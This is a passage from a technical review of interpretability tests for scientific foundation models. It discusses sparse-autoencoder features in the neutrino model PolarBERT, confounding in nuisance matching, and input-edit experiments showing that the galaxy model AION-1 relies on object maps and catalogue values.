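Dictionaries also need random baselines, because random features can look meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the feature directions or their activation patterns at random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When probes had to use only a few features, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with dictionaries trained on networks whose own weights were random. Testers of scientific models can compare a feature's activation with measured quantities, which is a stricter test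 than whether the feature has a plausible description.

### PolarBERT: from candidate features to validated ones

IceCube is an array of light sensors buried in Antarctic ice that records the flashes neutrinos produce when they interact there. PolarBERT is a neural network pretrained on simulated IceCube events and then adapted to reconstruct the neutrino's direction. It summarizes up to 127 light pulses as 256 numbers. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on these summaries, with an average of 16 active per event. They chose its size and sparsity from reconstruction quality and similar diagnostics, without using physical labels. The dictionary reproduced 99.4% of the variance in the summaries.

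They divided one million events into five separate sets:

| Purpose | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Training the dictionary | 75% |
| Checking its reconstructions | 10% |
| Finding candidate features | 7% |
| Confirming the candidates | 6% |
| Testing interventions | 2% |

This division prevents a feature from passing just because the same events suggested it and confirmed it.

The main concept was how clean an event is. IceCube marks a pulse as auxiliary if no neighbouring sensor on the same cable recorded light within a microsecond, since isolated pulses are more often noise. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues called an event clean if auxiliary pulses made up less than 5% of both its pulses and its total charge, a measure of the recorded light.

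In the association stage, they ranked the features by AUROC on the discovery events and required a score of at least 0.75. Feature 640 scored 0.91 on both the discovery events and the confirmation events, where the task was to separate bright, clean events from dim ones dominated by auxiliary pulses. They named it the bright-clean feature.

In the selectivity stage, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested whether other differences between these events explained the score. They matched events on five nuisance variables: the number of pulses, the total charge, the number of non-auxiliary pulses, and the neutrino's true zenith and azimuth angles. The lowest AUROC after matching was 0.79, so about 70% of the feature's advantage over guessing remained.

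The two pulse counts are hard to control for as nuisance variables because together they determine the auxiliary fraction, which is part of the definition of the classes. A clean event and an auxiliary-dominated one can't match closely on both counts, since events with equal counts have equal auxiliary fractions. Some difference in the counts must remain in the matched comparison, unless the strictest usable version left one of them out. For a feature that responds to auxiliary-dominated events, matching on the non-auxiliary count left no usable pairs. This does not undermine the finding that the feature tracks event quality, but the 0.79 was not obtained with everything else held equal.

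Brightness also remains part of the feature's meaning. Among clean events alone, it separated bright from dim ones with an AUROC of 0.82.

Several other candidates failed. The table gives their scores on the discovery events. "Enrichment" is how much more common clean events are among the 1% of events that activate the feature most strongly than in the whole sample.

| Feature | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Enrichment | Share of events that activate it | Verdict |
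|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 15.4 | 14% | Accepted |
| 1006 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 14.9 | 9% | Secondary |
| 751 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 6.1 | 13% | Rejected |
| 946 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 15.2 | 1% | Rejected |
| 973 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.1 | 41% | Not a named feature |

Naming a feature from its strongest examples can be misleading. Feature 946 has almost the same enrichment as the accepted feature, but after matching it predicts no better than chance. For feature 973, averaging events in bins hid nearly all the scatter. Its average activation rises steadily with total charge, with a rank correlation of about 0.92, but across individual events the correlation is only 0.05.

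Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained three more dictionaries with different seeds and looked for the bright-clean feature in each.

| | Dictionary 1 | Dictionary 2 | Dictionary 3 | Dictionary 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on confirmation events | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Lowest AUROC after matching | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Passed every control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A similar feature appeared in all four dictionaries and passed in three. The feature for auxiliary-dominated events passed only in the first, so the evidence for it is much weaker. But all four dictionaries come from the same trained network, and a PolarBERT trained from another seed could organise this information differently.

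Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the summaries vary most, also found the clean-event pattern. Its tenth component separated clean events with an AUROC of 0.85, or 0.73 after matching. The sparse autoencoder's dictionary isolates the pattern somewhat better.

The dictionary also missed information that the model contains. No feature in the final layer tracked an event's depth in the detector, but a dictionary for the second layer had one with an AUROC of 0.99, and matching barely changed that AUROC. For a measure of how closely the pulses follow a line, a probe on the full final summary reached an $R^2$ of 0.52, while the best single feature reached 0.12. The absence of a feature from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the quantity. Nor does the presence of a feature show that a prediction head uses it, and in PolarBERT this varied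 between heads.

### Dictionaries for galaxy images and fluid flows

*Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (Wu and Walmsley, 2025) compared dictionaries with principal components for two networks on Euclid images. One network had learned from the labels of Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. The other had learned without labels, by filling in hidden parts of three million images. For each feature, Wu and Walmsley took the strongest rank correlation with any Galaxy Zoo label, ignoring its sign, and then averaged these values over the leading features.

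| Features | Network trained on labels | Network trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 principal components | 0.618 | 0.455 |
| 5 dictionary features | 0.402 | 0.589 |
| 64 principal components | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| 64 dictionary features | 0.296 | 0.523 |
| Random features | 0.041 | 0.007 |

In the network trained on labels, the first few principal components align best with the volunteers' categories, probably because training made the main categories the largest sources of variation in the network's representations. Later components are hard to interpret, and the dictionary does better than they do. The dictionary also yielded candidate features outside the volunteers' scheme, such as dust lanes in edge-on galaxies and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions.

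The network trained without labels scores higher for 64 features, but most of the strongly aligned labels describe image problems, such as saturated stars and ghost reflections. Wu and Walmsley suspect that the network used much of its representation for these artefacts because it had to reconstruct them. An alignment score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which labels contributed to it. These correlations also correspond only to PolarBERT's association stage, so the new galaxy features still need matched tests.

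Features can be harder still to interpret in a model of fluids. Walrus is a foundation model that predicts how fluids and other continuous materials evolve. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers and obtained more than 20,000 features. They used enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid is swirling, to decide which to examine. In two dimensions it is

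$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac12\int \omega^2\,dA,$$

where $\omega$ is the local rate of rotation. They compared simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds, while varying the physical parameters. Some features played similar roles in several simulations, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond cleanly to any standard physical decomposition of the flow.

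The unfamiliar features alone are weak evidence against physical content, because a network could store a familiar quantity as a combination of several features. Physicists can likewise describe two orbiting bodies by their separate positions or by their centre of mass and separation, and either allows exact predictions. It is more concerning that the features recur only intermittently, because the same equations govern shear flow at every parameter setting. But a dictionary might contain several nearly interchangeable features, with a different one active in each simulation. To test this, researchers could fit a probe for a known quantity to many features at once in one simulation and apply it unchanged to the others. If the probe still works, the physical content is stable even though the individual features are not. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald caution that studying a single layer with a sparse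 autoencoder can create misleading structure.

### Whether agreement between models is evidence of physics

If independently trained models represent galaxies in the same way, they may have found the same physics. Borrell and colleagues tested this with eleven families of models, most of them trained on ordinary photographs, video or text. They fitted linear probes to predict redshift, stellar mass and specific star formation rate (star formation rate divided by stellar mass) from the models' representations of 45,000 galaxies. Each galaxy had images from both HSC and the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). The galaxies lie in COSMOS, a small region of sky that many telescopes have observed, so their properties are well measured.

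| Model | Main training data | Redshift (HSC / JWST) | Mass (HSC / JWST) | Star formation (HSC / JWST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroPTv2 Large | Galaxy images | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.36 |
| V-JEPA2 Giant | Video and photographs | 0.45 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.46 |
| ViT-MAE Base | Photographs | 0.34 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.28 |

Larger models generally had higher $R^2$ scores, and training on galaxies gave no clear advantage, which fits the scores that even untrained networks achieved.

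Borrell and colleagues also measured the angles between the probes' weight vectors. In every model, the direction for mass pointed partly towards the one for redshift and slightly away from the one for specific star formation. The link with star formation is astrophysical, since massive galaxies tend to form fewer stars for their mass, but the link with redshift comes mainly from the sample's brightness limit, the selection effect described earlier. Borrell and colleagues interpret the consistent angles as a sign that the models share a physical subspace.

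The labels alone could produce those angles. Rescale a representation so that its components are uncorrelated and have variance one, and suppose that probes read two centred quantities perfectly, with $y_1 = w_1\cdot h$ and $y_2 = w_2\cdot h$. Then the covariance of the quantities is $w_1\cdot w_2$, their variances are $\lVert w_1\rVert^2$ and $\lVert w_2\rVert^2$, and

$$\cos(w_1,w_2) = \mathrm{corr}(y_1,y_2).$$

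The cosine equals the correlation between the labels in any such representation, whatever the network learned. The match is looser in practice because real probes make errors and real representations are not rescaled this way. But a network trained on photographs could not have learned the brightness limit of a galaxy sample, so the selection effect must have entered through the galaxies used to fit the probes. Refitting the probes to a sample in which mass and redshift are uncorrelated would show whether any of the alignment remains.

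Borrell and colleagues also compared the representations without fitting probes. For each galaxy, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in two representations, measured the share of neighbours on both lists, and subtracted the overlap expected by chance. Across architectures, models that shared more neighbours with the others tended to have better probe scores, with rank correlations of 0.46 for JWST and 0.43 for HSC. The same relation held between representations of HSC images and DESI spectra. Borrell and colleagues argue that only shared physical content could cause this, because images and spectra have almost no low-level statistics in common. But the overlap was at most 1.4%. Both kinds of data also record a galaxy's colour, which correlates with all three probed quantities and might produce that much agreement by itself.

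Deleting the three probe directions from pairs of models reduced the neighbour overlap by 7% on average, while deleting three random directions increased it by 7%. The probe directions therefore contribute to the agreement between models, but probes also pick up correlates, so the deleted directions could contain colour and size as well as mass and redshift. The random deletions are also a weak control, because three random directions out of hundreds usually account for very little of a representation's variation.

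Models can also agree because they share training data. Several of the families were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. ImageNet has no galaxy category, so shared galaxy images are unlikely to explain their agreement, but the models could have learned the same general image filters.

Models of molecules and materials give clearer evidence on this question. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. As the models predicted energies more accurately, their representations became more like those of the best model, even within a single model family. But training data influenced the representations more than architecture did. The representations of a version of MACE trained on small molecules differed from those of nearly all the models trained on materials,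 including another version of MACE with a very similar design.

When models trained on materials were given molecules unlike their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. By global measures, the models' representations were more similar on these inputs than on familiar ones, while their energy predictions were worse. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models remain limited by their training data and do not yet encode a universal structure of matter.

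Agreement between models is reasonable evidence that a pattern in their representations is not an accident of one training run. It is much weaker evidence that the pattern represents the physical quantity it is named for, because models trained on the same population can all learn the same correlations. The most informative comparison would use models trained on different populations and test them on objects for which the usual correlations fail.

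### How sampling changes the verdict

The choice of objects can change a probe's score even when the model stays the same. Kendiukhov first tested a redshift probe on AION-1 with the opening rows of a galaxy catalogue and got an $R^2$ of 0.48. A random sample from the same catalogue gave 0.91. The file lists galaxies by sky position, so the opening rows covered a single field of 2.3 by 2.5 degrees.

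The score depends on the spread of the labels as well as on the probe's error:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the labels}}.$$

Galaxies cluster, so a small field may contain only a few common redshifts. If the probe's error was the same in both samples, the field's redshifts would need a variance of $0.09/0.52 \approx 17\%$ of the full catalogue's, or a spread about 42% as wide, to account for the two scores. The two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the field's redshifts were that narrowly spread or the probe trained on one field was worse. Reporting the error in redshift units, together with the spread of the labels, would distinguish the two explanations.

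Splitting the catalogue randomly into training and test sets is the right way to estimate the probe's average performance over the catalogue. But it puts neighbouring galaxies in both sets, so a tester who wants to know how the probe will do on new regions of the sky should train it on many fields and test it on entirely separate ones.

Sampling can also create apparent structure in a dictionary's features. In PolarBERT, 61 of the 91 features active enough to test varied with an event's horizontal direction. IceCube's hexagonal layout should produce a pattern with six peaks, but no feature had one, and 52 were most active over one broad range of directions. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues attribute this to an uneven distribution of events in the sample.

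Pooling different objects can inflate a correlation. When Kendiukhov gave AION-1 an object map from another galaxy, the model's brightness estimates correlated at 0.73 with the light inside the map across the sample. Within individual galaxies, changes in the estimate correlated at only 0.09 with changes in that light. Bright galaxies have more light under almost any map, so most of the pooled correlation reflected differences between galaxies.

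### What nuisance matching leaves behind

Matching works only as well as the measurements of the nuisance variables. In the abundance example, suppose a representation encodes a star's exact metallicity $m$ and nothing else about its abundance $a$. A tester matches stars on a catalogue metallicity that has independent Gaussian error of standard deviation $\sigma$. Among stars with the same catalogue value, the true metallicity still varies, with variance $\delta^2 = \sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. The probe's output $0.9m$ therefore still correlates with the abundance:

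$$r = \frac{0.9\,\delta}{\sqrt{0.81\,\delta^2 + 0.19}}.$$

If the catalogue error is a tenth of the true spread in metallicity, $r$ is 0.20. If it is three tenths, $r$ is 0.51. The probe would appear to work after matching, although it has no information about the abundance beyond what metallicity predicts. Testers can check for this by adding noise to the nuisance variable and matching again. If the probe then seems to work better, measurement error probably accounts for part of the original result.

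Unmeasured variables are harder to control for. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (Press, 2025) demonstrates this with a deliberately implausible hypothesis, that drinking alcohol directly leads people to misuse inhalants. In a survey of 56,705 people, alcohol use still predicted the use of spray paint, amyl nitrite and nitrous oxide after adjustment for more than 20 other variables. An unmeasured trait, such as thrill-seeking, could explain the remaining association.

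Press then simulated a simpler case, in which one hidden yes-or-no variable influences every answer and no answer affects another. Any two answers have a correlation of $b^2$. After adjustment for $k-1$ of the other answers, regression still finds a false effect of one answer on another, with a log-odds coefficient of about

$$\beta \approx \frac{3b^2}{k}.$$

With correlations of 0.1 and five adjustment variables, the coefficient is $0.3/6 = 0.05$. By Press's formula for the statistical error, this coefficient is about 3 standard errors in a sample of 60,000 and 13 in a sample of a million. A larger sample makes the false effect look more certain, and adding nuisance variables shrinks it only slowly.

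Press used regression rather than matching, but both methods can adjust only for recorded variables. For example, PolarBERT's five nuisance variables do not include the neutrino's energy, which affects both how much light an event produces and how that light is distributed. Total charge only partly substitutes for energy. In a simulation, researchers can avoid the problem by generating pairs of events that differ only in the property under test. With real observations, they can sometimes change one signal in the recorded data and leave the rest of the input unchanged.

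## Editing the input to find what a prediction depends on

Editing an input avoids the problem of unmeasured variables, because the original and edited versions come from the same object. If a researcher edits only one part of the input and the prediction changes, the edit caused the change.

### Designing an edit and its control

*ISAAC* (2026), a method for auditing models that predict whether a drug binds to a protein, gives a convenient notation. Divide the input $x$ into components $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(M)}$, choose a set $S$ of them, and choose an operation $\phi$, such as shifting or replacing. The edited input is

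$$x_S^{(m)} = \begin{cases}\phi(x^{(m)}) & \text{if } m \in S,\\ x^{(m)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a model $f$, the effect of the edit is $f(x_S) - f(x)$, where $x_S$ is the input $x$ with the set $S$ edited. The matched control applies the same operation to a different set of the same size. To test whether a model uses an iron line, for example, a researcher could flatten the pixels that contain the line, then flatten equally many pixels in a nearby part of the spectrum with no lines. The model uses the line if the first edit changes the prediction much more than the second.

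An edit can also change a prediction just because the edited input is unlike anything in the training data. Taking the replacement from another real object reduces this risk, as does preserving everything the edit is not meant to change. Zhang and colleagues tested whether AION-1 uses a galaxy's extent by replacing galaxy images with small round blobs, and they gave each blob the same brightness as the galaxy it replaced. They matched the brightness in the central part of the image because AION-1's tokeniser reads only that part. Matching it over the whole frame would have made the typical blob 1.3 times as bright as it should be in the part the model receives.

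Software faults can also cause large changes in a prediction. Kendiukhov found that the released AION-1 code gives wrong answers when a user requests several quantities at once. With an image and a spectrum as input, the median redshift error was 0.0038 when redshift was the only request and 0.83 when the user also asked for a brightness.

### What gradients leave open

Gradient-based attribution is a cheaper way to look for influential inputs. For a spectrum with flux $F_\lambda$ at wavelength $\lambda$ and a predicted abundance $\hat y$, it computes

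$$g_\lambda = \left|\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial F_\lambda}\right|,$$

the rate at which the prediction changes with the flux at each wavelength. A single calculation covers the whole spectrum, with no need for a separate edit at each line.

*Generalization from Low- to Moderate-Resolution Spectra with Neural Networks* (Zhao, Ting and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a small network that predicts a star's iron content. The network was trained on about 90,000 spectra from the Chinese survey LAMOST and tested on DESI spectra. For 79 stars with less than a tenth of the Sun's iron, its sensitivity peaked at known absorption lines. The strongest peak was at hydrogen-beta, followed by magnesium lines near 5,170 ångströms and then the iron lines. The network responded to iron lines in DESI spectra even before any training on that survey.

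Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network first estimates temperature and gravity from hydrogen, then overall metal content from magnesium, and finally refines the result with iron. A human spectroscopist might work similarly, because the depth of an iron line depends on temperature as well as on iron content, so a peak at hydrogen-beta doesn't indicate a fault. The magnesium peak is harder to interpret because magnesium correlates with iron. The network could be using it as a substitute for iron, as Hattori's model probably did with sodium.

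The gradients are compatible with that account but don't establish it. They measure how the prediction responds to a very small change in each pixel, and taking the absolute value discards whether the prediction rises or falls. They can also miss a signal that the prediction depends on. Suppose a prediction rises with line strength $s$ up to $s = 1$ and then stays constant. For a star with $s = 3$ the gradient is zero, but removing the line lowers the prediction by the full amount it rose between $s = 0$ and $s = 1$.

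A researcher could test whether the network uses magnesium as a substitute for iron by editing the magnesium lines in a star's spectrum. Theoretical spectra would show how those lines change in a real star with more magnesium but the same iron content, temperature and gravity. If the predicted iron content rises after the edit, the network is using magnesium as a substitute. It would then tend to underestimate iron in stars from Gaia-Enceladus, which have less magnesium than native stars with the same iron content.

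### Moving AION-1's object map

AION-1 is well suited to input edits because one of its inputs is an object map. Parker and colleagues built these maps from the survey's fitted galaxy models. For each source, they painted an ellipse that encloses half of its light, in one of five shades to indicate the source's type. The map shows each detected source's position, size and shape, and a researcher can move the map without changing the galaxy image.

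Kendiukhov made two such edits for 480 galaxies. One moved the map by 25 pixels, about a quarter of the image's width, and the other replaced it with another galaxy's map. As a control, Kendiukhov shifted the token for one sky coordinate by 250 steps. The table gives the changes in AION-1's outputs, in units of each output's typical spread.

| Output | Map moved | Another galaxy's map | Control |
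|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness in green light | 0.630 | 0.110 | 0.0004 |
| Brightness in near-infrared light | 20.55 | 9.83 | 0.0047 |
| Size | 1.313 | 0.718 | 0.0025 |
| Ellipticity (one component) | 0.435 | 0.931 | 0.0036 |
| Redshift | 0.580 | 0.312 | 0.0028 |

Every output changed by about 110 to 4,400 times as much as under the control, partly because the control had almost no effect. The change in physical units is easier to interpret. In a sample of 240 galaxies, moving the map lowered the median estimate of green brightness from 6.71 to 1.55 units. The estimate for the typical galaxy fell by 79%, although all of the galaxy's light was still in the image. Using another galaxy's map lowered the median to 4.93.

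Ellipticity is the only output that the wrong map degraded more than the moved map did. That makes sense if the model gets a galaxy's shape from the map, because a moved map still has the right shape. Adding a DESI spectrum cut the effect of a wrong map on redshift about a hundredfold, from 0.312 to 0.003, but hardly changed the effect on ellipticity (0.931 to 0.895). A spectrum determines redshift very well but contains little information about a galaxy's shape.

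The control changes one token while the edits to the map change many, so it does not meet *ISAAC*'s standard for a properly matched control. Kendiukhov's experiment on overlapping galaxies provides a better comparison.

### Source detection or enclosed light

The estimated brightness could fall when the map moves for two reasons. AION-1 might add up the light inside the marked outline, as astronomers do in aperture photometry, so that a misplaced outline contains mostly empty sky. Or it might use the map as a switch and report a bright galaxy only if the map marks a source at the centre.

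Changing the size of the outline helps to show whether the model adds up the light inside it or treats it as a switch. If the model added up the light, enlarging the outline would raise the estimate and shrinking it would lower the estimate gradually. Kendiukhov found that enlarging it by 10 pixels made little difference, while shrinking it by 5 pixels made the estimate collapse. All the edits that caused a collapse also gave about the same low value, as expected if the outline acts as a switch.

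Kendiukhov then compared nine kinds of edit within individual galaxies. Changes in estimated brightness correlated at 0.47 with how much of the centre the map covered and at 0.30 with how much light it enclosed. This favours the switch only slightly, because an edit that uncovers the centre usually removes light too.

The best evidence comes from the overlapping galaxies mentioned earlier, for which Kendiukhov marked either the central galaxy alone or its neighbours as well. Both maps cover the centre, but they enclose different amounts of light. For each image, Kendiukhov computed

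$$R = \frac{\text{change in estimated brightness}}{\text{change in enclosed light}},$$

which should be about 1 if the model adds up the enclosed light and about 0 if it only needs a source at the centre. In 231 overlapping systems the result was −0.012. In 322 systems where the central galaxy supplied at most 70% of the light, it was −0.006, with no trend towards more severe overlaps.

Both maps in each pair use outlines that the survey's software produced, so unrealistic shapes can't explain this result. The experiment also supplies the control that was missing earlier, since the two maps differ in many tokens. The estimate hardly changed, so changing many tokens is not enough to cause a collapse.

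When Kendiukhov replaced the real map with the same centred disc for every galaxy, the typical brightness error rose from 0.069 to 0.222 magnitudes. The disc marks a source in the right place but with the wrong size and shape. AION-1's brightness estimate therefore seems to depend on whether and how the map marks the central galaxy, but not on how the map divides light between that galaxy and its neighbours.

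### When the catalogue and the image disagree

Other catalogue products have an even stronger influence. Kendiukhov asked AION-1 for a galaxy's green brightness, gave it the image, and added either correct or wrong catalogue values for the other three filters. The typical errors, in magnitudes, were:

| Input | Error |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.067 |
| Image and correct brightness in the other filters | 0.034 |
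| Image and wrong brightness in the other filters | 0.621 |
| Image and correct object map | 0.069 |
| Image and another galaxy's object map | 0.168 |

Without catalogue values, the model's error was 0.067 magnitudes, or about 6% in brightness. With wrong values, the error was about nine times as large, at 0.62 magnitudes, or a factor of 1.8 in brightness. It is reasonable for the predictions to change somewhat with the catalogue values, because a galaxy's brightness in one filter helps to predict its brightness in another. But a model that detected the conflict between the catalogue and the image could have ignored the catalogue and relied on the image.

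The first two rows suggest why AION-1 doesn't. Suppose the image and the catalogue give independent estimates with Gaussian errors. The best combination then gives the catalogue a weight of

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.034}{0.067}\right)^2 \approx 0.74,$$

so about three quarters of any catalogue error passes into the answer. The two estimates are not fully independent, since the same software produced the catalogue values in all the filters, but the calculation shows that heavy dependence on the catalogue can be close to optimal on the training data. It becomes harmful only when the catalogue is wrong by far more than usual, and a model that rarely sees such cases in training has little reason to learn to detect them.

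Kendiukhov describes this as a preference for catalogue products over pixels. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that the preference is not general. They trained a head to predict redshift from AION-1's representation of the image and nine catalogue values, then changed the image and left the catalogue values correct. The head's $R^2$ fell from 0.931 to 0.556 with the compact blobs and to 0.766 with heavily blurred images, both below the 0.869 scored by a separate head trained on the catalogue values alone. With another galaxy's image, the wrong pixels overrode the correct catalogue values, and $R^2$ fell to −0.13, worse than always predicting the average redshift.

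To check that the head was responding to a galaxy's extent rather than to strange-looking images, Zhang and colleagues sorted the galaxies by how much of their light falls outside DESI's fibre.

| Input ($R^2$ for redshift) | Most compact fifth | Most extended fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue values alone | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| With original image | 0.906 | 0.934 |
| With compact blob | 0.671 | 0.309 |
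| With blurred image | 0.540 | 0.793 |

The compact blobs worsened predictions most for extended galaxies, while blurring worsened them most for compact ones. If the predictions had worsened only because the edited images were unfamiliar, the two edits would probably not have shown opposite trends. The edits also removed spiral arms and colour differences within each galaxy, so the change in extent may not explain all of the decline.

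The two studies predicted different quantities and read them from the model in different ways, but both found that AION-1 fails to discount an input that contradicts the others. Which input has the most influence depends on the prediction.

A larger model did not solve the problem. Kendiukhov gave the same 240 galaxies to the 314-million-parameter and 860-million-parameter versions. Replacing a galaxy's object map with another galaxy's changed the estimated brightness by 0.147 magnitudes in the smaller model and 0.237 in the larger one, and the estimated redshift by 0.033 and 0.044. This comparison covered only the object map, so it does not show whether the larger model also depends more on wrong catalogue brightness. With only two models, something other than size may have caused the difference.

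### Removing spectral lines

When AION-1 has a spectrum, it uses the lines that astronomers would use to measure redshift. A line with wavelength $\lambda_{\text{rest}}$ in the galaxy reaches the telescope at

$$\lambda_{\text{obs}} = (1+z)\,\lambda_{\text{rest}}.$$

Kendiukhov removed one window of eight tokens at a time, about 205 ångströms, from each galaxy's spectrum and recorded how much AION-1's redshift prediction changed. The same spectral line can fall in different windows for galaxies at different redshifts. Hydrogen-alpha, a red line at 6,563 ångströms that is bright in star-forming galaxies, appears at 7,876 ångströms for a galaxy at redshift 0.2 and at 8,532 for one at 0.3. Kendiukhov therefore divided each window's wavelength by $1+z$ to convert it to the galaxy's rest frame, then averaged the responses over many galaxies.

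This averaging separates spectral lines in the galaxies from artefacts of the instrument. A line has the same rest wavelength in every galaxy, so its effect adds up in the rest frame, while the effect of a detector flaw spreads out because the flaw stays at the same observed wavelength. The contrast of the response was 32.5 in the rest frame, compared with 4.4 in the observed frame and 2.95 when Kendiukhov assigned the redshifts to the wrong galaxies.

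The highest peak was at 6,643 ångströms, within one bin of hydrogen-alpha. The windows are too wide to separate hydrogen-alpha from the nitrogen lines on either side. This group of lines had a weight of 25.0 on Kendiukhov's scale, followed by magnesium (15.4), sodium (12.8), the calcium lines and spectral break near 4,000 ångströms (8.1), and oxygen (6.8). A group of infrared calcium lines had a weight of only 0.10. At the sample's median redshift, those lines lie beyond the tokeniser's range, so they serve as a natural negative control.

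Kendiukhov had predicted that a model this dependent on particular lines would, without them, mistake one line for another and get the redshift badly wrong. For example, a galaxy at redshift 0.2 has its sodium lines near 7,070 ångströms. A model that mistook them for hydrogen-alpha would predict a redshift of 0.08.

The experiment refuted that prediction. Removing the hydrogen-alpha window made 6.1% of 2,865 previously correct redshifts wrong, while removing an equally wide window without important lines made only one wrong. But only 5.7% of the failures were consistent with mistaking one spectral line for another, compared with the 43.4% expected from random errors. All of them were modest upward shifts.

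Most of these failures occurred because Kendiukhov used the mean of AION-1's predicted distribution as the redshift estimate. AION-1 returns a probability for each redshift code, and the codes are evenly spaced from 0 to 6, although the earlier estimate of their width assumed they were closer together at common redshifts. The galaxies lie near the bottom of that range, so any extra uncertainty raises the mean. In a subsample of 612 galaxies, 5.7% of the redshift estimates failed when Kendiukhov used the mean, compared with 1.1% for the median.

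The median error in that subsample barely changed, from 0.00285 to 0.00293, while the entropy of the distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, rose 2.4 times. So losing hydrogen-alpha usually made the model less certain rather than confidently wrong. Its uncertainty estimates are still unreliable. Even with complete spectra, its 99% intervals contained the true redshift only 75% of the time, which Kendiukhov attributes mainly to the coarse redshift codes.

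AION-1 handles a missing line much better than a wrong map, probably because of its training. It learned to make predictions with information missing by filling in hidden tokens, but its training data seldom paired an image with a map that contradicted it.

### The cost to a redshift measurement

A dependence on object maps matters in practice only if the maps are sometimes wrong. Among 5,000 images from the Legacy Surveys, Kendiukhov found 184 (3.68%) in which no marked source covered the target galaxy. Map errors matter most for measurements that average over many galaxies, because averaging cancels random errors but not a consistent shift.

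Cosmologists measure how matter clusters at different epochs by sorting galaxies into redshift bins. *The LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration (DESC) Science Requirements Document* (2018) sets limits on the errors for the Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey. For the final analysis of galaxy clustering, the error in a bin's mean redshift must not exceed $0.003(1+z)$, or 0.0036 at redshift 0.2. This limit comes from an error budget in which the correctable errors together may be 0.62 times as large as the statistical uncertainty. The error in the mean redshift may contribute $0.8/\sqrt6 \approx 0.33$ of that, or about a fifth of the statistical uncertainty.

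If a fraction $q$ of the galaxies in a bin have faulty maps, and the faults shift their redshifts by $\delta$ on average, the bin's mean moves by

$$\Delta\langle z\rangle = q\,\delta.$$

With $q = 0.0368$, the mean reaches its limit when $\delta$ is about $0.08(1+z)$.

Kendiukhov estimated the shift with 960 galaxies, divided into four bins by true redshift. In each of 40 simulated assignments, Kendiukhov chose 3.68% of the galaxies at random, gave each of them one of the 184 faulty maps, and compared the bin means with those from the correct maps. In the worst bin, the median shift was 0.71 times the limit, and the shift exceeded the limit in 12 of the 40 assignments.

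Those 12 assignments do not mean that a real survey has a 30% chance of exceeding the limit. Each assignment had only about 35 faulty maps, or roughly nine per bin, so the result depended heavily on which galaxies received them. Reporting the worst of four noisy bins also raises the median. A real survey has far more galaxies in each bin, so the random variation would largely average out. A steady shift would remain, but this sample is too small to measure it precisely.

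The choice of faulty map also made a large difference. Using a completely blank map to represent a missed galaxy shifted the worst bin by 2.7 times the limit. The comparable run with real faulty maps gave a shift of 0.68 times the limit, so using blank maps overstated the effect fourfold. None of the 184 real failures produced a blank map, because the software still marked neighbouring sources and often part of the target's surroundings.

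The rate of real failures varies with brightness. The software missed 0.33% of targets in the brightest eighth of the sample and 7.62% in the second-faintest eighth. When Kendiukhov chose the missed galaxies according to these rates, the median shift rose from 0.71 to 0.88 times the limit, a difference well within the scatter between assignments. Brightness and redshift are only loosely related in this sample of bright galaxies, but the same failures could matter more in a deeper survey, where fainter galaxies tend to be more distant.

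Misplaced maps could be a bigger problem than missed galaxies. The centre of the marked region was more than 10 pixels from the target in 11.7% of images. Adding displacements of the observed sizes raised the worst shift to 8.3 times the limit and put three of the four bins over it. Kendiukhov treats this as an upper bound because some displacements reflect lopsided galaxies rather than errors. With spectra as well as images, the worst shift was 0.006 times the limit without the displacements and 0.37 times the limit with them.

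Cosmologists could also detect and correct such a shift, though AION-1's own output would not reveal it. The requirements document estimates that comparing the positions of the survey's galaxies with those of galaxies whose redshifts are known could determine a bin's mean redshift to about $0.0004(1+z)$ under favourable conditions. A shift of 0.71 times the limit, or $0.0021(1+z)$, is about five times that uncertainty.

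### Withholding the object map

The simplest remedy is not to give AION-1 the map. Kendiukhov compared the typical errors for 480 galaxies with different inputs.

| Input | Brightness error (magnitudes) | Redshift error |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Image and real map | 0.069 | 0.127 |
| Image and the same disc for every galaxy | 0.222 | 0.157 |
| Image and spectrum | 0.053 | 0.0034 |
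| Image, spectrum and real map | 0.058 | 0.0038 |

The redshift errors are larger than necessary because they are calculated from the mean of the distribution, but they can still be compared between rows. Leaving out the map slightly improved the redshift predictions and made no clear difference to the brightness predictions. It also prevents a faulty map from affecting the result. Replacing the map with a generic disc was much worse than leaving it out or using the real one.

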